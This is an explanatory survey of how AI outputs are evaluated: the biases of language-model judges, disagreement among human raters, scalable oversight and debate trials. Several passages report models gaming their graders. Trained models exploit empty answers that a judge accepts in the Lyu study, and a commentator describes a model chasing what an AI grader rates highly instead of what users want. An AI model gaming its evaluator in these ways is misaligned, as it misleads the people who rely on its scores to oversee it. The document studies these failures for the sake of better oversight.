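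On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent.

Medical researchers face the same problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. They use similar methods, called latent class models, which treat the patient's true condition as an unobserved variable. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that test errors are often not independent because the tests work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood. Researchers can allow for this if they know which tests are likely to err together. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is still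 much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. Similarly, a flawed estimate from several evaluators may be better than treating one reward model as the truth.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, neither contradicts itself and the error stays hidden. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in the same 10 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in six of them, the check detects six shared errors and misses four. It also works less well for models trained to be consistent, because they seldom contradict themselves.

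### Which checks fail differently?

An evaluator that works differently from the proxy is less likely to share its mistakes. For example, a confident explanation may persuade a language model that a program works, but it doesn't affect whether the program crashes when run. Tests can still miss a fault, particularly if the same model wrote both the program and the tests and misunderstood the task both times.

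Formal proof has a similar strength and weakness. A proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules, so persuasive wording can't hide a gap in the argument. But someone has to translate the problem into formal language first. If the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a language model that misread the problem may approve the translation.

Physical outcomes can expose mistakes that observers make when they judge by appearance. A touch sensor, for example, could have shown that the robotic hand only appeared to grasp the ball. Outcomes such as a patient's recovery are slow to observe, and they are noisy because they depend on much besides the AI's advice. Averaging over enough cases can reduce this noise, but not an error that evaluators share.

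Mechanical checks also make mistakes. Chen first graded answers with a program that looked for the first letter of a multiple-choice option, and later found that it had misjudged wordy answers. Correcting the grader changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. A language model would be unlikely to make this mistake, so it helps to use both kinds of check. When they disagree, a person can read the answer to find out which one failed.

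Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside references that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. With only one reference, any error in it affects the comparison with every judge, so it looks like an error the judges share. In theory, a second reference with unrelated errors makes it possible to tell the two apart. When they tried to turn this into a guarantee for real mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful bound, and they estimated that they would need about 100,000. The choice of reference mattered even more outside mathematics. The scores of two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended questions.

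Checks that fail differently also tend to cover only part of what people want. METR's maintainers rejected code that passed its tests, sometimes because it was badly written. If a developer optimises against a few tests and uses a larger set as the reference, neither evaluator measures readability, so they share that error however reliably they detect faults. Some outputs, such as a comforting reply to someone who is grieving, can't be checked by running a program or proving a theorem, so the reference has to be the judgment of a person or of a language model trained on what people have written.

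## Can a language model serve as the stronger evaluator?

A language model is far cheaper than a person, and developers commonly use one as the reference evaluator when no program can check an answer. They call it an "LLM judge" (LLM is short for large language model). The developer writes a prompt containing instructions, the question, the answer to evaluate, and sometimes a rubric or a correct solution. The model replies with a verdict and usually an explanation.

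*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats for using a language model as a judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, typically out of ten. Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 verdicts per question and scoring them takes ten, but single scores can miss small differences. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4's ten-point scores reliably separated only three levels of quality, with everything from 6 to 10 in the top level. Such a judge might not detect that training had lowered a model's answers from a 9 to a 7.

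A language model's verdict can also change when it is asked again. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recorded how likely a judge was to prefer each answer in a pair. For 43 per cent of pairs, that probability was between 20 and 80 per cent, so a second run could easily have produced the opposite verdict.

Judges became popular because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic scores such as ROUGE mostly count shared words. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, provide rewards for reinforcement learning and filter training data. Language models therefore often serve as both the proxy and the reference. Some developers fine-tune a smaller model as a judge, which often works better than prompting a frontier model, according to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

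*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation systems either treat judges' outputs as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. Even a standard described as human may come largely from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly compare a judge with another model.

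### How well do judges agree with people?

Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85 per cent of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Including all of these cases as ties lowers the figures to 66 and 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

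GPT-4 was not necessarily a better judge than the people. Suppose each person independently sides with the majority view 90 per cent of the time. Two people then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 90 per cent of the time. High agreement with individuals shows that a judge is close to the typical opinion, which may be wrong.

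Agreement was also higher when the chatbots differed more in quality. It was about 70 per cent when two chatbots were nearly equal and close to 100 per cent when one was much better. This makes overoptimization harder to study, because successive versions of a model differ least near the peak of the curve.

Newer judges have not always done better on harder tasks. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether a news article supported the claims in a summary. They matched the human labels 70 to 74 per cent of the time. Their verdicts correlated with the labels at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained specifically for this task.

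The human raters agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, so the labels were unreliable, and the specialised model may have learned some of the raters' habits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, so they were evidently applying a similar standard, though it differed slightly from the raters'.

Reported agreement with experts is also low in some specialist fields. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, puts it at 64 to 68 per cent in areas such as dietetics, mental health and legal reasoning. Such figures mean little unless we also know how often the experts agreed with one another. The three psychiatrists who rated AI replies to mental health messages agreed rather poorly.

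### Order, length and authorship

The easiest bias to measure is a preference for an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and an early Claude model in 24 per cent. When the order mattered, all three usually favoured the first answer. This was a hard test, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

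The bias persists in newer models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models released between October 2025 and August 2026 on pairs of research proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging a model's answers over both orders cancels the bias but doesn't improve the model's judgement. Baig and colleagues averaged in this way, and models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

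To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each chose the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, but GPT-4 did so in only two. More recent judges can penalise length. In the rubric experiment, the panel of frontier models usually chose the shorter answers without the rubric and the longer ones with it. Whether a judge favours longer or shorter answers therefore depends heavily on the criteria the developer gives it.

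A model's preference for its own writing is harder to establish. GPT-4's answers won about 10 per cent more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and the early Claude model's answers won about 25 per cent more often when that model was the judge. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and GPT-4 and the Claude model also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

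*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites later studies that found models rating their own outputs more favourably. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, which suggests that judges also favour related models. A developer who uses a single family of models throughout, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, can't tell which of the judge's faults are specific to that family.

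### Style and confidence

Zheng and colleagues also found that training can raise the score a judge gives a model without improving the model's knowledge much. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and the average score GPT-4 gave its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3 per cent. Training on far more conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1 per cent, but the score from GPT-4 only to 6.00.

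Some of the first jump surely reflected real improvement, because a model with no training in conversation is bad at answering questions. But a developer who watched only GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of the later improvement in knowledge.

A language model can also accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten maths problems, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct, although it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading reduced the failures to six, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The failures fell to three when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate conversation and then put that solution in the grading prompt.

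Each research proposal in Baig and colleagues' study answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but recent models often did so anyway. When two proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive 42 per cent of the models' explanations. Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

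The older biases also persist. *EuroExec* (2026) used a frontier model to judge answers about business decisions and reproduced the biases described in earlier research on the first attempt. It tested only one judge, and it recommends human experts for open-ended tasks like these.

### Training against a judge

Each of these biases could let a model earn a high score without a good answer. When a developer trains a model against the judge, the model learns to exploit only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first.

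The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward, while a separate checking program, not used in training, recorded which answers were actually correct. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates its exposure.

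For example, suppose the model writes 256 answers at each training step. If 2 per cent of them are of one empty kind and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, that kind earns about three rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). If another kind makes up only 0.5 per cent of the answers and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those, it earns about one. Training reinforces whatever earns rewards, so Lyu and colleagues expected the first kind to become common sooner, even though the judge is worse at spotting the second.

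The model exploited a weakness in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge accepted that kind most often in only six of these runs, and the model had produced it most often in only two. In six further runs with only two planted kinds, the researchers recorded their prediction before training and were right every time. Exposure did not predict what happened later, since in several runs another kind that the judge accepted more readily took over.

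Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one to earn a reward, so training reinforces it much more strongly than on an easy problem, where several correct answers also earn rewards.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from being exploited. Lyu and colleagues used as judges the small fine-tuned verifier that had collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiment and the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 against 93.3 per cent), but on hard problems the trained model exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned version also accepted the planted answers more often.

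The experiment explains how exploitation begins but not how common it is. The model naturally produced these empty answers only 19 times in about 175,000, so the researchers planted them in earlier training data. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The newest judge they tested, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 kinds. The method also needs a list of weaknesses, and plausible but wrong solutions are much harder to list than empty answers.

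The same reasoning applies to a judge that serves as the reference. Its weaknesses do little harm if training never pushes the model to exploit them. They matter if the proxy shares them, because training will then produce more of the bad answers that both accept. Before training, a developer could therefore test whether the reference rejects the bad answers that the proxy accepts.

Automatic detectors might catch some of what the judges miss. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six for games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Judged against the labels of three experts, about 78 per cent of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors caught about 82 per cent of reward hacking cases. But some of them compare the proxy reward with the true one, so somebody has to supply the true reward. Most of the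 data had no expert labels, and the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three detectors agreed, a method they acknowledge is circular.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

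### Can a few true labels correct a judge?

A developer can correct for a judge's biases by measuring its overall error on a small sample and subtracting it. Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and find that the judge's pass rate on those 200 is 6 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 74 per cent. On average the method gives the right result, and it works whatever the cause of the bias, so the developer does not need a list of the judge's biases, which would never be complete.

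The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from having checked only 200 answers. Dorner and colleagues asked how much the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the verdicts can make each true label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model gets its answers right. Each true label is then worth at most two, so even an unlimited supply of free verdicts can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

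For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes in marking the answers. The judge is most useful if it flags all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 100 right ones. Even then, a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so with the judge's help, 100 true labels are worth 180 without it. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, 100 labels are worth only about 125. In both cases, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, which limits how much it can help the developer count the model's mistakes.

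Without correction, such a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and five others, while model B is right on the same 80 and 15 others. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, because B disagrees with it more often.

High agreement does not rule this out. A judge that agrees with the true labels 90 per cent of the time for every model could score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, one could trust its ranking of two models only if their true scores differed by more than 20 points.

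In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to four. Correcting a judge can also save money in other ways. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that, in a test of finding the best few items in a list, a corrected cheap judge could reach a given level of success more cheaply than a frontier judge. But the frontier judge found all the best items for about 42 cents.

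The correction needs labels from another source, which matters for the relative definition. If the developer treats the experts' labels as true, the experts are the reference evaluator and the judge helps the developer get more out of their work. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to people. If hurried crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their verdicts add little to those of the experts.

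### Judging research proposals

Some developers hope that AI models will help with AI safety research, which would require the models to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether they can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored at least two points apart, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

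The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these preferences 60 per cent of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion matched the preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, but most of the other models did not improve in the same way.

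With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so small differences between models mean little. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is larger.

The comparison may be unfair to the models because they had no discussion stage. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* also noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web, and estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. On that view, neither the researchers nor the models gave a considered opinion. A deeper limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so a model that foresaw which ones would succeed would lose marks wherever the researchers had guessed wrong.

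### Above, level with or below people

When models are judged against human labels, a model can do better than an individual grader but not better than the consensus. Showing that a model is a stronger evaluator than the consensus requires other evidence. In theoretical physics, that evidence was a calculation. The specialists checked it before accepting that GPT-6 Astra had been right and their own solutions were wrong.

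Measured results can serve the same purpose. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of machine-learning experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The score depended on the experiments' results, so human opinion didn't limit it. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computing, although the margin of error was wide. *TasteVal* tests designing experiments rather than judging other people's ideas, but this result suggests that the poor results on TASTE don't reflect a general inability to do research.

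A model judge is therefore most likely to be better than people when the verdict depends on a long calculation or on checking details, and someone can confirm the result afterwards. It is about as good as an ordinary grader at choosing between chatbot answers that clearly differ in quality. Current evidence suggests it is worse than experienced researchers at choosing between untried proposals. Any of these comparisons can change once a developer trains a model against the judge or a closely related one, because the answers will no longer resemble those on which the judge was evaluated.

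When a human grader's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the grader GPT-4's reasons. The graders called GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their own in 34 per cent. Their willingness to change doesn't by itself show whether they learned something they had missed or gave up a sound judgement because the explanation was fluent.

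## Do human judgements converge with more time and care?

When a grader's quick verdict looks doubtful, the natural remedy is to ask someone with more time, training or information. Overoptimization experiments rely on this remedy when they use careful people as the reference evaluator. It works best if people agree more when they judge more carefully. If careful people disagree as much as hurried ones, a developer who pays for more careful judgements may get a different verdict that is no more authoritative.

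Suppose several people score the same answers, first in two minutes each and then in an hour, with access to sources. As they take more care, one of three things can happen:

- They converge on one answer.
- They converge on a range. Some verdicts drop out as mistakes, but more than one remains, and the judges accept that each is reasonable.
- They stay divided or move further apart, and each side thinks the other is wrong.

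People's scores differ partly because they make slips and partly because they have different standards. If the two are independent, their variances add. Suppose the total variance starts at 4, with 3 from slips and 1 from standards. Halving the variance from slips lowers the total to 2.5, and halving it again lowers the total to 1.75, but more care can't bring the total below 1 unless people also change their standards. If reflection makes their standards more different, the total can rise even as the slips disappear.

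More care can also make people more accurate but less likely to agree. If everyone at first overlooks an error in an answer, and more time lets half of them find it, accuracy rises from zero to 50 per cent, but two people picked at random now agree only about half the time.

### Hurried and careful raters

Machine translation provides one of the largest comparisons. WMT, an annual competition, ranks translation systems by human scores. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators score the 2020 entries again, along with some human translations, without knowing which were which. The professionals read whole documents and marked each error, usually deducting five points for a major one and one for a minor one.

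For translations from Chinese into English, the official scores came from crowdworkers, who ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked that translation second and another human translation first, well ahead of every machine. For English into German, a human translation that linguists had phrased as freely as possible came last of ten in the official ranking. The professionals ranked it third, behind only the two other human translations.

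The official raters also worked differently, so expertise may not explain the whole change. The raters for Chinese compared each translation with an English reference text, and the raters for German included researchers and translators. In a better-controlled test, crowdworkers and a second group of professionals used the same 0–6 scale. The crowdworkers ranked the two human translations from Chinese second and seventh of ten, while the professionals ranked them first and second. The professionals gave three ratings per sentence instead of one, though, which makes their averages less noisy.

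The two groups of professionals, using different methods, mostly agreed about which systems were better. They agreed much less about individual sentences, for which the rank correlation between the methods was about 0.5. Translators who used the same method also differed in strictness. For Chinese, the strictest deducted nearly 80 per cent more points on average than the most lenient. Agreement about systems is often enough to detect Goodhart failure, which depends on average scores.

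Hurried raters can also be wrong about the direction of a change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in a cautious, ordinary or assertive tone. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors as the tone became more assertive, marking them in 7.1 per cent of cautious answers, 4.3 per cent of ordinary ones and 2.2 per cent of assertive ones. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found that errors became more common, rising from 12.5 per cent of cautious answers to 20.3 per cent of ordinary ones and 24.6 per cent of assertive ones.

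If a developer trained a model to sound more assertive, the crowdworkers would probably report fewer errors and the researchers more, which is the strong form of Goodhart failure. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the order of their error counts across tones is less certain than the large gap between their counts and the crowdworkers'. They also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. In an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers had agreed with one another fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Someone looking only at that agreement would have had little reason to suspect that they might be missing so many errors.

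Some tasks are hard even when people know what to look for. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Participants were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9 per cent when it was the newer GPT-3, no better than guessing. Agreement among participants on the GPT-3 task was close to zero. Yet they chose "definitely" about half the time for both models.

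Clark and colleagues asked people to judge whether texts were written by a human or a machine. When participants explained their answers, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. They also disagreed about whether features such as formality suggested a human or a machine. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new participants. The most effective used three practice texts with explanations and raised accuracy to only 55 per cent.

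### Disagreements that more ratings don't remove

Collecting more ratings can show whether disagreement is random, though it differs from taking more care over each rating. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs of sentences. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. For example, a woman on a beach is almost certainly outside, but we can't tell whether her hair is brown.

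If each pair has one right answer and people only make random errors, their ratings should cluster around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several. For most pairs, the two models predicted the ten ratings set aside about equally well. Where they differed, the model that allowed several clusters nearly always did better. For those pairs, a new group of raters would probably divide in much the same way.

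The disagreements also persisted when raters saw more or less context. This is good evidence that not all disagreement is noise, but weaker evidence about careful judgement, because the raters earned 30 cents for every 20 pairs and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions brief to find out how people interpret language without much guidance. Precise rules about what counts as a valid inference would probably have removed some of the disagreement.

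People can also agree on a question that has more than one reasonable answer. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a case in which 82 of 100 people thought that technological advancement implied advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways.

### Talking it over

Discussion can resolve a disagreement if one person has noticed something that the others missed. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowdworkers were trained to argue well and then argued about their answers over several turns. On a task based on the word game Codenames, their accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. Over several turns, people can uncover a misunderstanding that they would miss in a single exchange of reasons.

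Few disputes about AI outputs have answers as definite as those in a word game. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied how people discussed their disagreements on one objective task and one subjective task. Whether they could resolve a case depended on how much they disagreed at first, their reasons for disagreeing, and the amount and quality of their discussion.

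*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a way to act on such differences. The method first measures whether people are individually unsure about a case or hold firm but conflicting views. Unsure people receive more context, while people with conflicting views discuss the case and try to write a guideline for similar ones. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, disagreement fell by 22.2 per cent in a task about the similarity of words and by 11.2 per cent in one about toxic comments, so most of it remained. A guideline can also produce agreement without showing that either side was mistaken, and another group might have written a different one.

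### Help from a model

Another way to improve human judgement is to give people an AI assistant. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which means supervising models that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Sandwiching is one way to study this problem, using tasks on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model, and experts then check how well they did.

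Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with existing answer keys in place of experts. On MMLU exam questions, people averaged 57.2 per cent alone and 75.4 per cent with a chat assistant, while the assistant's best score by itself was 65.6. On questions about a long story, with a five-minute limit, people averaged 48.6 per cent alone and 76.8 with the assistant, which scored 66.9 by itself. The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one exceptionally good performer from each group because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model.

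Help raised accuracy and also raised average confidence, from 54 to 80 per cent on the exam questions and from 38 to 75 per cent on the story questions. Confidence became a better guide to accuracy on the story questions but a worse one on the exam questions. When the combined vote of the four assisted people reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on an exam question, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

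Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy would stop helping once the model knew everything its supervisors did.

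In their own larger experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that such answers were right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The group with the list averaged 73 per cent and the group without it 74, while accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

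Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73 per cent. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the two assisted groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 assisted people, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but we would expect this pattern if GPT-4's answers had pulled people towards the same verdicts without making them more accurate on average.

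Models can also help by pointing out flaws. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. This should help people judge a summary, but they still have to decide which flaws are real and how much each matters.

### Debate trials

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope false claims will be harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

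*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. The claims concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants read a debate of three short rounds and couldn't question the debaters. Some also took part in a group discussion, and the researchers separately calculated how groups would have voted.

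| Claims | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The largest individual gain in the newer trial began from an unusually low score. Only about 90 people were in that condition, so a final score of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. Data from a separate set of people, who read a debate before discussing it in groups, support the result. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the debate, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 62.2 per cent after the discussion, which lasted three to ten minutes.

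Debate also seems to make confidence more informative. In the COVID-19 trial, people's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. People with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20.0 per cent more confident after hearing one adviser, compared with 9.9 per cent after a debate. In the newer trial, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for everyone.

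In both trials, the alternative to debate was an adviser who was wrong half the time, but a real assistant might be right much more often. Recchia and colleagues ran another, more realistic experiment with a GPT-3.5 assistant whose own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. People who first read arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who only talked to the assistant. The arguments had no significant overall benefit, though they seemed to help when the assistant was wrong. So debate can improve judgement when the alternative is a one-sided adviser, but it may add little to a usually reliable assistant.

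### Why reflection may not converge

Careful people can reach different judgements because they started with different cases. Suppose two graders believe that a medical answer should mention every serious risk but should not overwhelm a frightened patient. The first grader begins with a case in which a patient came to harm because an answer left out a risk, and decides that completeness comes first. The second begins with a patient who panicked at a long list of risks and skipped treatment, and decides that reassurance comes first. Each then judges later cases by the rule they adopted, so with practice both may become more consistent while disagreeing more with each other.

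In a 2015 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts as much as it affected those of other academics. Requiring people to pause and consider other versions of a puzzle didn't reduce the effect.

People's judgements also depend on which arguments they hear. In the COVID-19 trial, people who questioned a single adviser were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser defended the truth, but in only 37 per cent when the adviser defended the wrong answer. They had three rounds of questions, and sessions in the trial lasted about 11 minutes on average. More time with the same adviser would not necessarily have corrected this.

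Discussion can also push like-minded people further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. In Colorado in 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other political questions in separate groups. Opinions within the groups became more alike, which would have looked like convergence to someone who observed only one city, but the two cities moved further apart.

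In a simple model, judges who are all willing to compromise can still stay divided if they ignore scores too far from their own. Suppose three judges give an answer 2, 4 and 8 points out of 10. In each round, each judge moves to the average of all the scores, including their own, that are within 3 points of theirs. The first two meet at 3, the third stays at 8, and the scores then stop changing. If the limit is 5 points instead, the judges move to 3, about 4.7 and 6 in the first round, and all reach about 4.6 in the second.

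Pressure to agree can make a group less accurate. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some copies to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. People may behave differently, but the result shows why a unanimous verdict is hard to interpret if the judges knew they had to agree.

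People who spend longer on a task don't always take more care, because they get tired. The freelancers' 48 questions required about 16 hours of research each. In the first wave of that experiment, people with the extra list of research questions did slightly worse than those without it, perhaps because the list divided their attention. The difference disappeared in a second wave with better instructions and a bonus for right answers. Earlier research found that people rely more on automated answers when they have a lot to keep in mind.

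Reflection can also change what someone is judging. Hosking and colleagues asked some people to look for particular errors before giving an overall score, and asked others only for the overall score. Errors counted more heavily in the first group's scores. Those people may have judged more carefully because they had noticed more, but the checklist may also have made them care more about errors than they otherwise would have, at the expense of qualities it left out. The scores are consistent with both explanations. If a developer used the checklist group as the reference evaluator, a fall in the group's scores might reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the list.

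### Peirce's case for convergence

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the best-known argument that inquiry converges. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light, which one person might calculate from the apparent movement of the stars, another from eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third from an experiment on Earth. Their first results may differ, but they move towards the same value as each person improves their method.

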